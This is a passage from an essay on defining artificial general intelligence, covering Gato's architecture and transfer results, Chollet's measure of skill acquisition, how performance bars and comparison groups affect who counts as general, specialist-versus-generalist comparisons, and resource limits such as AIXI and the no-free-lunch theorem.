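DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single network that used the same parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains the best-known example for this step of the definition because people disagreed about whether it was one general system or a set of specialists stored in one network.

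Gato works like a language model, which predicts the next token (a numbered unit of text) from the tokens before it. The researchers extended this method by turning every other kind of data into units of the same sequence:

- They cut text into pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0.
- They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small network turned each square into a list of numbers of the kind that also represents a token.
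- Button presses were already whole numbers, so they needed no conversion.
- For continuous quantities, such as joint angles and torques (turning forces), they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal steps and numbered the steps from 32,000, to keep them apart from the words. Larger values were first compressed into that range.

A torque of 0.25, for example, is 62.5 percent of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls in step 640 and becomes token 32,640.

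A recording of a robot at work then becomes one long sequence of what the robot observed, what it did, what it observed next, and so on. During training, Gato learned to predict only the text and actions in these sequences, not the images or other observations. A user gives it a prompt, such as a demonstration of the task, and then the first observation. Gato produces an action one token at a time, the robot or game carries it out, and the next observation is added to the sequence. Gato could use only the latest 1,024 tokens.

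Gato had 1.2 billion parameters, less than 1 percent as many as GPT-3. The researchers kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

### What Gato could do

Gato trained on 604 tasks and reached more than half the expert score on over 450 of them. A score of 0 means acting at random, and 100 percent means matching the expert for that task, usually the program whose recordings Gato learned from. Whether half is enough depends on the required level of performance, which is a separate choice. The task count overstates Gato's breadth, because 254 of the 604 tasks took place in DeepMind Lab, a single family of simulated 3D worlds.

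Breadth also seems to have lowered Gato's performance. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a version that the researchers trained only on Atari did so in 44. They took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better.

Gato had trained on all of these tasks. To test whether it could learn new ones, the researchers held back four. They would have preferred to teach it each task with a demonstration in the prompt, but 1,024 tokens were too few for a useful one. Instead they fine-tuned it, training it further on a limited number of demonstrations. They used a smaller version of the network to save computation and compared four starting points: training on all the other data, training only on other tasks from the same domain, training only on text and images, and no earlier training.

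| Held-back task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole on a cart | All the data gave the best results, ahead of the same domain only. Text and images alone did not help. |
| Assemble a part with a simulated robot arm | All the data was best by a small margin. Text and images alone made the results worse. |
| Collect apples in a 3D world | The same domain was enough to approach the maximum score. Text and images alone also helped. |
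| Play the Atari game Boxing | The network with no earlier training did best. |

The researchers suggested that Boxing looks too different from the other data for learning to transfer. In a separate experiment, a real robot that had only stacked red blocks on blue ones had to stack blue on green. Gato succeeded 60 percent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 0.5 percent for a network trained from scratch on the new task. The gain is large, but the two tasks are closely related.

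### The dispute over Gato

Readers on AI forums immediately disagreed about what Gato had achieved. One asked whether a system with these scores was an AGI, and another replied that it was a "sub-human-level AGI". A pure breadth definition partly supports this answer, because Gato perceived and acted in language, vision and movement, and so would pass with k set to three and a low enough standard.

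Some critics objected that Gato only imitated. It learned its control tasks from recordings, mostly of programs that had mastered them by trial and error, and never experimented for itself. It also didn't try out actions in a model of the world, as an agent called Dreamer does. On this view, even a much larger Gato that could do every job in the economy would owe most of its intelligence to the people and programs it copied.

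Defenders replied that imitators can outperform the agents they copy, that a network trained to predict what happens next may learn to simulate it, and that a network with fixed parameters can still learn from its prompt. These are good reasons not to dismiss imitation in general, but they are weaker as a defence of Gato because its prompt could hold so little.

Another objection was that a folder of files could do everything Gato did. The folder would contain all the expert programs and a script that loaded the right one for each task. It would do Gato's control tasks at least as well in most cases, and prompting Gato would be like choosing a file. Oliver Sourbut made a related criticism in *Gato's generalisation*, suggesting that Gato might be a new method of distillation, which packs what other systems have learned into one network, rather than a step towards generalisation. The Gato paper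 did not contain enough information to tell.

Comparing Gato to a folder of expert programs is not quite fair. Some of Gato's data came from people, and some expert programs rely on exact information from a simulator that a real robot would not have. More importantly, the comparison fails if Gato can use what it learned on one task to help with another, because a folder of separate programs can't do that. Training on all the data beat training on the same domain in two of the four held-back tasks, so critics overstated their case when they called Gato's transfer results mostly or entirely negative. But they also proposed a more demanding test, which was to compare Gato with the expert program for the most similar task after spending all the available computation on fine-tuning that program. The researchers did not run this test, so the results don't show that training on hundreds of unrelated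 tasks was worthwhile.

Other assessments were also mixed. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a commentary on Gato, found little of interest in one giant network doing what 600 small ones could do, but found it impressive that fine-tuned Gato beat task-specific models in three of the four cases. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review by researchers who work on robots and simulated agents, judged that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework". Defenders pointed out that the first GPT language model was also worse than specialist programs at almost everything. They expected transfer to grow with size and training.

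### Transfer in later agents

Later agents have shown clearer transfer, especially between similar tasks. In 2023, researchers from 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 different robots in a project called Open X-Embodiment. A model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50 percent more often than a laboratory's own method when that laboratory had little data. Only a much larger model benefited from the pooled data when the laboratory already had plenty. In 2024, DeepMind reported similar results for SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D video games. A version trained on every game but one did nearly as well in the missing game, on average, as one trained only on that game.

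There is also evidence of transfer from language and images to movement. DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) began as a model trained on text and images from the web, and then learned to control a robot arm. When someone asked it to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, although its robot training had never covered such requests. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for an earlier model without the web training. The web training helped RT-2 choose when to use the movements from its robot training, but did not teach it new ones.

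*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) took a similar approach over a wider range, adapting a model that understood text and images so that it could also move objects, navigate, play video games and operate software. The agent matched or beat some specialist systems. On a task that involved picking up objects, it succeeded 83 percent of the time in scenes it had not seen before, more than a specialist that had learned with exact information from the simulator. The experiments also indicated that training on several domains together was important.

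Mixing domains can also do harm. *OmniActor* (2025) trained one model to operate software on a screen and to control a robot, and found that the two kinds of data interfered with each other. The early layers of the network benefited from both, while the later layers did better when each kind of data had its own parameters. The final model therefore shares its early layers and splits the later ones. A strict rule about shared parameters would count the split against the model, even though the split allowed it to benefit from both domains.

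None of this shows that transfer works between every pair of domains. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described Gato as the agent trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks, so the later results mostly cover narrower ranges of tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a generalist agent should acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physics and the effects of actions, rather than learn a separate model for every task. It presents this as a research goal, not as something agents already do reliably.

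### Chollet's measure of skill acquisition

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, proposed a way to deal with systems like the box that learn by brute force. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can "buy" skill at a task by building in knowledge or adding training data. With unlimited data, a program that stores a huge number of situations with the right response to each, and looks up the nearest match, could master any video game but would barely generalise. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

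Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task and a single course of training, the measure comes to:

ω × θ × GD / (P + E)

- ω is the value that the examiner places on the task, and θ is the level of skill required.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that someone would still have to work out if they already had the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples.
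- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contained before training on the task.
- E stands for experience, the amount of relevant new information that the system received during training, divided by the length of the solution.

"The solution" means the shortest program that reaches the required level. Its length is measured in bits, like K in Legg and Hutter's formula. The full measure averages over possible courses of training and all the tasks the examiner chooses.

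Suppose a system needs 10,000 examples to learn a new domain from scratch, but only 1,000 after training on other domains, a saving of 0.9. It's tempting to conclude that Chollet's measure makes the experienced system ten times as intelligent, but that depends on what it learned from the other domains. Anything it knew before it started on the new domain counts as priors, and priors are in the denominator along with experience. Let the solution be 1,000 bits long, and consider two possibilities:

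| | Examples | Relevant bits per example | P | E | P + E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, from scratch | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 1, after other domains | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Case 2, from scratch | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Case 2, after other domains | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In case 1, the other domains supplied 900 of the 1,000 bits. The experienced system had less to learn but was no better at learning, so the denominator stays the same. Its score may fall, because GD is lower when the system already contains most of the solution. In case 2, the system that starts from scratch absorbs only a fifth of the information it sees, and Chollet counts information again each time a slow learner has to see it. The experienced system got half the solution from the other domains and also learned from them to absorb everything it sees. With GD unchanged, its score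 is five times as high.

The saving is 0.9 in both cases. This makes it the better number for detecting a set of specialists, because it shows whether the domains are connected at all. Chollet's measure shows whether they are connected by shared facts or by a better way of learning.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because no program can find the shortest solution in every case. He also accepts that it is generally impractical to quantify everything a system already knows, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. That is a serious limitation for models trained on much of the internet. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to it.

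### Learning in training and learning while running

A system may be general because engineers can train it to do almost anything, or because it can learn almost anything while running. The language models of the mid-2020s were far more general in the first sense. A model that scored well on doctoral-level science exams could lose repeatedly at noughts and crosses without working out how to stop losing, whereas a person would usually adjust after a few defeats.

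The gap has narrowed since then, and the best models of late 2026 do very well at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which they have to learn as they play. But these games are small and self-contained. A model with fixed parameters also loses what it has learned when the session ends, unless the software around it saves notes, whereas a mouse that has learned its way around a barn still knows it the next day.

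Under the working definition, engineers may not reprogram a system between domains. They probably should not be allowed to retrain it either. If engineers choose the examples, run the training and check the results, as they did when they fine-tuned Gato, some of the credit for the new skill belongs to them. This objection would not apply to a system that gathered its own examples and updated itself.

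To apply the condition, an examiner can keep several domains secret until the developers have finished the system. Chollet calls the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met "developer-aware generalization". For models trained on so much text, the domains may have to be newly invented, such as readings from a new kind of sensor. The examiner gives the system a fixed number of examples and no help from engineers, and gives the same examples to an untrained network of similar design. The box with the training script will do no better than the untrained network. The examiner can't make an untrained copy of a person or a mouse, so can only check whether each reaches the required level with the examples provided.

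Testing a system on one secret domain is not enough, because the result can depend on which domain the examiner picks. Even with help from engineers, Gato would have looked like a general learner on the pole-on-a-cart task but like a set of specialists on the Atari game Boxing.

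## Setting how well the system must perform in each domain

Even if one system does all the work, someone has to decide how well it must perform in each domain. In the working definition, this required level is t(d). If t(d) is set low, a system that is poor at everything counts as general, but if it is set at a specialist's level, no human does.

### What happens as the bar moves

Doing better than chance is a very low standard. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets about 25 percent of the answers right. A system that answers 290 of 1,000 questions correctly is almost certainly doing more than guessing, but nobody would rely on it. By this standard, a system that scored 29 percent on such a test in each of five domains would pass in all five.

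Most proposals set a higher bar by comparing the system with people. Suppose a system does better than 95 percent of adults in one domain, which puts it at the 95th percentile, and is at the 60th, 40th, 30th and 20th percentiles in four others. The number of domains it passes depends on the bar:

| Required level | Domains passed |
|---|---|
| Better than chance | 5 |
| 25th percentile | 4 |
| Median (50th percentile) | 2 |
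| 90th percentile | 1 |

With k at three, the system is general at the first two levels but not at the others. The verdict depends only on the system's third-best result, which is at the 40th percentile, so the system passes at any bar up to that percentile and fails at any higher one. An examiner can publish the percentile along with the verdict, so that readers who prefer another bar can reach their own.

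### How many people would pass

An ordinary adult should meet the required level, but setting it at the median excludes half of all adults in each domain. If ten abilities were independent, only (1/2)^10 of people, or 1 in 1,024, would be at or above the median in all ten. At the 90th percentile, the share would be (1/10)^10, or 1 in 10 billion, so probably no living adult would qualify.

Human abilities are not independent. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which makes all-round high scores more common. The following figures assume that each ability follows a bell curve and that every pair has the same correlation:

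| Correlation between abilities | Median or better in all ten | 90th percentile or better in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 27 | about 1 in 8,600 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | about 1 in 620 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |

Even when scores in different domains have a correlation of 0.5, ten out of eleven people fall below the median in at least one domain. Few people therefore meet the standard "at least average at everything", although it sounds like a description of an ordinary person.

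Requiring fewer domains helps a little. If abilities are independent, about 1 person in 18 reaches the median in at least eight of the ten domains. Lowering the bar helps much more. With the bar at the 10th percentile, 35 percent of people pass in all ten domains, and at the 1st percentile, 90 percent do. A definition that requires every domain and is meant to include nearly everyone therefore needs a bar close to the bottom of the human range. Lowering the bar doesn't help someone born blind, who passes only if the definition requires fewer domains.

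### The Levels of AGI grid

Instead of choosing one bar, Morris and colleagues use several. Their grid has a column for narrow systems and another for general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows are levels of performance. The examples date from September 2023:

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
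| 0, no AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass small jobs to people |
| 1, emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program with simple rules | ChatGPT |
| 2, competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
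| 5, superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. In 2023 the leading chatbots were "competent" at short essays and simple programs but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics, so the paper placed them at level 1.

The grid deals with half of the dilemma, because a broad but weak system can count as general without anyone mistaking it for a good one. The grid also explains some disagreements about whether AGI exists. Morris and colleagues place the claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI at level 1, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4.

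However, Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the general column, whether any are compulsory and how many a system must pass. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody could list everything a general system can do. They are not quite consistent about the pass mark. They write that a system that passes the majority of such a benchmark has the corresponding generality for practical purposes, but they expect the eventual pass mark to be a very high percentage. A system that reached the median on 70 out of 100 tasks would meet the first standard but probably not the second.

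Some of the same researchers returned to this gap in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Examiners would give a system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the share of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

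Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark, but they describe what various profiles would mean. In their view, a system below the human median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". If each pair of the ten faculties had a correlation of 0.5, ten out of eleven people in the sample would also fit that description. The description is too harsh for a system that is slightly below the median in one faculty, so its full profile is more informative. A breadth definition would also have to split up perception, because a system that sees very well but cannot hear could get a middling score overall.

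### Which people to compare with

A percentile means little unless we know the comparison group. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's written English only with that of literate, fluent people. Suppose one adult in ten plays chess, and every player is better than every non-player. The median player is then at the 95th percentile of all adults. A program that plays equally well would rate as competent compared with players, but as expert compared with all adults.

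In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends comparing machines with skilled people on the ground that employers hire specialists, so a machine that beats a randomly chosen person at accounting is of little interest to them. That is a good reason if the question is about work, but a weaker one if it is about generality, because the comparison group changes from task to task. Almost no one could match the median accountant, the median translator and the median programmer at all three jobs, as the machine would have to.

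Other proposals use a single group for everything. Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compare machines with a "well-educated adult". Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, prefer the population of the whole world, because many claims about "human level" rest on whichever students or online workers were easiest to recruit. They measure the difficulty of a question by

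L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would answer correctly. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the researchers gave a language model the results of groups whose age, schooling and country they knew, and asked it to estimate p. When they checked the method on groups with known results, the errors of its best version were low. But they left out every question that needed a picture, so their scales can't yet set a bar for vision, let alone for movement.

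The choice of comparison group matters less for much of seeing, hearing and moving than for chess or accounting, because most adults practise seeing, hearing and moving every day. An examiner can also avoid percentiles by listing tasks the system must do, such as crossing an unfamiliar room without knocking anything over, picking out a named object on a crowded table, or carrying out a spoken request. Psychologists call such a standard criterion-referenced. The examiner can try the tasks on people first and keep those that nearly everyone with the relevant sense or ability can do. A mouse or a robot could then pass in some domains without anyone assigning it a human percentile.

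### Whether a definition may exclude most people

Some critics object to definitions of AGI that most humans would fail, because people are the standard example of general intelligence. If a definition requires a system to do anything that a human can do on a computer, for instance, it includes Einstein's physics as well as everyday office work. AGI then seems distant because machines fail a standard that nearly all people also fail, and the public may overlook how much machines can already do. These critics would define AGI by the abilities of an average person and keep the word "superintelligence" for systems that match or exceed the best humans.

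Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, now divides it in a similar way. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* reports that he uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He would count a system as minimal AGI if it passed a broad set of typical tasks and teams of people then searched for months without finding a weak point. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objects that measuring AGI by typical human performance moves the goalposts, because he and Legg had discussed the term somewhat differently a year earlier.

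Defenders of a high bar reply that people's hopes and fears about AGI depend on abilities that most people lack. An average adult can't design a vaccine, break into a well-defended computer network or found a new branch of mathematics. If "AGI" comes to mean a machine with average abilities, readers who have heard for years that AGI could end disease or human control of the world will misunderstand the term. Supporters of a lower bar respond that the best-known warnings were about superintelligence.

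The reply is right about what matters to most people, but it does not show that rare abilities are part of generality. A program that could only design viruses would be very dangerous but narrow, while a system with average abilities might change the economy if a company could run millions of copies cheaply. One label can't serve as a warning of both. Anyone worried about a particular ability should test for it and act on the result, whether or not the system counts as general. OpenAI announced "the AGI era" in September 2026, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A company that makes such an announcement should state which standard of performance it means.

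A compromise is to require what a median person could do after a month of training. Most people don't know the rules of chess, for instance, but many could play a reasonable game after a month of lessons. This standard takes learning into account without requiring genius, but someone has to decide what counts as a month of training for a machine.

### Armstrong's doubt about generalists

Another objection is that generality may be the wrong goal. Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, questions the assumption that one of the best ways to excel in a particular domain is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise. Researchers had expected chess and quiz shows to require broad understanding, but narrow programs won at both. He adds that correlated scores on human intelligence tests do not show that people are good at everything. For example, we would be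 hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated computer program does.

He illustrates the doubt with a simple model. An AI has three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three:

| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the scores favours balance, because a very low score drags down the product. Yet if all three systems take the same effort to build, the specialist is the best choice. Armstrong considers whether engineers could combine several specialists, but supposes that this works badly. Combining a (100, 5, 5) system with a (5, 100, 5) system might give only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. He concludes that the most effective and dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general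 intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow kind.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal effort. Suppose instead that effort is the sum of the three scores. A total effort of 30 then allows either (10, 10, 10), with a power of 1,000, or (20, 5, 5), with a power of 500, so the generalist is more powerful. Armstrong presents the model as a possibility rather than a finding, and he is still convinced that general intelligence is possible and deserves the most worry.

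In the discussion of the essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a problem from evolution. Humans learned to specialise in chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other fields before evolution produced any species with a special intelligence for them. This needs explaining if building a generalist and letting it specialise is a poor method. Armstrong answered that most animal intelligence is very specialised, and that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot once a society can build on its past. His answer explains human success fairly well, but it also means accepting that a modest general ability can lead to a great many specialised ones.

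Even if Armstrong is right about what to build, his argument doesn't count against a breadth definition, which is meant to measure how wide a system's competence is. With a bar of 10, the definition correctly counts his generalist as competent in three domains and his specialist in one, although the specialist has two and a half times the power.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. They write that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning, and that we call this range of abilities general because we can't perceive what lies outside it.

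Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history. They argue that Carlsen is bad at chess by the standard of computers, and that writing a program that plays far better is not especially hard. His highest tournament rating was 2882, while *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the chess engine Stockfish a rating of 3652. Under the usual rating formula, a player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the opponent's lead in rating points. Stockfish's lead is 770 points, so Carlsen would be expected to score about one point in 85 games. This is only a rough estimate, because people and engines have separate rating lists.

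The comparison shows that the best human specialist can be weak by a machine's standards. It doesn't show that Carlsen is narrow, because excellence and generality are different properties. He can also hold a conversation, cross a street and learn a new card game, while Stockfish can only play chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument against definitions that cover every possible task. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a problem for definitions that require high performance in all computable environments, though a smaller one if learning one task helps with others, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept it sometimes does. It doesn't affect a definition with a short list of domains. They would object to calling such a definition "general", but we often use the word for things that don't cover everything, such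 as a general store. LeCun's public dispute with Demis Hassabis over whether the human brain is general is also partly about resource limits, because the answer depends partly on how much time and memory we imagine the brain having.

They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure SAI by how quickly the system acquires new skills. It doesn't need to have all the skills at once, and they expect the best systems to combine specialised parts. For example, they think different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry.

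Measuring adaptation has advantages: a system that can learn what it needs doesn't have to start with every skill, and nobody has to keep extending a list of finished skills. But SAI shares the difficulties they find in AGI. They reject OpenAI's definition as impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing, yet "any task humans can do" is also a growing set. An examiner measuring the speed of learning still has to choose which skills the system will learn. They also leave "useful" undefined and don't specify whether exceeding humans means outperforming typical people or the best ones.

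More importantly, SAI demands great generality, since a learner that could overtake people at any human task would have a wider range than any person or system that has ever existed. The proposal defines generality by what a system can learn rather than what it can already do, which its proponents acknowledge is close to what Chollet proposed in 2019. It may be a good goal for research, but it is less helpful for classifying existing systems because its bar is so high that humans, mice and chess engines all fail.

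### General models against specialist systems

Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that a system that does two unrelated jobs is unlikely to beat the specialists at either. Recent comparisons have had mixed results.

Results in chess support them. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a chess network to a small language model and trained the combined system to explain its moves. The system reached an estimated rating of 2697 on Lichess, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. Two general models about a thousand times as large, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 2071 and 2201. At those ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about five points in 100 games against the specialist. Chess engines that don't explain their moves are stronger still.

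In programming contests, general training has done much better. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, OpenAI gave its o1 model extra training on programming and added a strategy hand-designed for the event. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and used hand-made rules to choose which to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the system scored 213 points, about average for a contestant. A later model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems without such a strategy, above the gold-medal mark of roughly 360. It had learned by itself to check its answers against simple, slow programs. But o3 was also newer and trained with much more computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialising.

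A result from the 2026 olympiad suggests that specialising for one event now adds little. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model that scored 535.4 points during the contest, 37.1 more than the best human. Using the developers' standard method, without adaptations for the event, it averaged 521.72 over five later runs, which ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The adaptations may have helped, but the difference is much smaller than the spread between those runs. Even without them, the model was somewhat specialised, since its developers had trained it for programming contests.

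Medicine has produced opposite results. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that general models beat AI tools made for doctors. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports a similar finding in *Nature Medicine*, where the newer models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. On another test, *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 also scored well above the best specialised medical model, though small medical models did about as well as some larger general ones.

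By contrast, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that doctors preferred the specialist system, OpenEvidence. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions from doctors, without knowing which system wrote each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost slightly more comparisons than they won, and GPT-5.5's loss rate was 21.1 points higher than its win rate.

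The questions came from OpenEvidence's own platform, which may have favoured it. OpenEvidence also came first on questions from an outside benchmark, but by a smaller margin of 14.1 points. The two sets of results may differ because a benchmark scores answers against a marking scheme, while practising doctors also care about sources and usefulness. Spichak, who reviewed the controversy for a medical journal, notes that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

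Vision is the domain closest to the concerns of a breadth definition, and whether a general model beats a specialist there depends on whether the specialist has trained for the exact test. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026), researchers turned an image generator into a general vision model and asked it to label every part of photographs of city streets. It scored 69.9 for how well its regions matched the correct ones, while SAM 3, a model made for outlining objects, scored 65.2. Neither had trained on that collection of photographs, and a specialist trained on them scored 84.2.

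Results are similar for judging distance from a single photograph. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) compares specialist models with image generators on four collections of photographs. On one set of indoor scenes, the specialists' estimates were off by about 5 or 6 percent, and those of several well-known image generators by 11 to 13 percent. But one generator, Qwen-Edit, came close to the specialists indoors and beat them on a set of driving scenes. It processed 1.5 images a minute, while the fastest specialist processed 828.

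Specialists seem to do best at fixed tasks for which engineers can supply almost unlimited practice or closely matched examples. General models do best at tasks that draw on knowledge and reasoning from many other areas, and they can also excel at several things at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100 percent on a computer-security test, and led in software engineering and in operating a computer. These results are strong evidence that a generalist need not be mediocre, but weaker evidence of perceptual breadth, because the model does all of this work through text and screens.

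These comparisons also show why the best narrow system makes a poor bar for generality. Before the 1990s the best chess players were human, so a machine could have met a specialist-level bar by playing as well as the world champion. Today it would have to match Stockfish. If engineers released a better engine, a system that had only just passed would then fail, even though it hadn't changed. A bar based on what nearly all adults can do is much more stable, and an examiner interested in excellence can separately compare the system with specialists in each domain.

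## Fixing the time, computation and data the system may use

A required level of performance means little without fixed limits on R, the resources the system may use. Someone who knows no Finnish can translate a page of it in a month with a dictionary and a grammar book, but they cannot interpret a live conversation.

A breadth definition that leaves R open fails in one of two ways. If readers assume unlimited computation, brute search counts as general, because it could pass in one domain after another without learning anything. A very short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end. Chess has more than 10^44 legal positions, so a computer that examined a billion billion of them a second would need about a billion times the age of the universe, but a definition with no time limit allows that. Brute search also works for movement. If a program controls a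 robot arm with seven joints and picks one of ten settings for each joint ten times a second, a five-second reach has 10^350 possible sequences. With a good enough simulator, the program could try them all and keep one that catches a falling glass.

If readers assume realistic limits on time, computation and data, every system has to favour some problems over others, so a definition that requires success at every possible problem excludes every system, including people.

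### AIXI and unlimited computation

The purest case of unlimited computation is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. It gets the highest possible score on the measure he later developed with Legg. At each moment AIXI does the following:

1. It finds every program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given what it did.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), so shorter programs count for more.
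3. It considers every possible plan up to some horizon, works out the reward each program predicts for it, and averages the predictions by weight.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

Suppose AIXI has pressed a button three times, a lamp has lit each time, and only two programs fit these results. A 5-bit program always lights the lamp, and a 9-bit program lights it three times and never again. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so AIXI assigns a probability of 16/17, or about 94 percent, to the lamp lighting on the fourth press. If the lamp stays dark, AIXI discards the shorter program and relies on the longer one.

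No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI would have to wait forever to find out whether certain programs fit its observations. Some programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. Hutter also described a limited version that considers only programs up to a length l and gives each one t steps. Its computing time grows roughly as t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, less than 13 letters of ordinary text, there are about 10^30 programs to try. A computer that ran a billion billion of them a second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action. Cruder approximations have learned simple games, such as noughts and crosses.

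AIXI's environment also does not change while it calculates, and its hardware is not part of that environment. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects to separating software from everything else in this way, because a system's success depends on its software, the hardware that runs it, and the environment, which includes the people who judge the result. He concludes that claims about performance based on the software alone are pointless. An examiner's verdict therefore applies to a system on particular hardware. The same network might catch a glass when it runs in a data centre but miss it when it runs on a phone.

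### The no-free-lunch theorem

People who doubt that anything could be general often cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact statement. Let X be a finite set of places to look, Y a finite set of values that a place can have, and F the set of all functions from X to Y. Each function is one possible way the values could be arranged. A search algorithm looks at one place at a time, never at the same place twice, and learns nothing except the values it finds. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any number of looks m, any score k and any scoring method c:

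Σ δ(k, c(f, m, a)) = Σ δ(k, c(f, m, b)), summed over every f in F

Here c(f, m, a) is the score of algorithm a on function f after m looks, and δ is 1 if the two quantities in the brackets are equal and 0 if they aren't. Each side therefore counts the functions on which an algorithm scores exactly k. The two counts are always equal, so all algorithms have the same average score if every function is equally likely.

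For example, if each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements of prizes. Carla opens box 1 and then box 2. Dan opens box 1, then box 2 if he found a prize or box 3 if he didn't.

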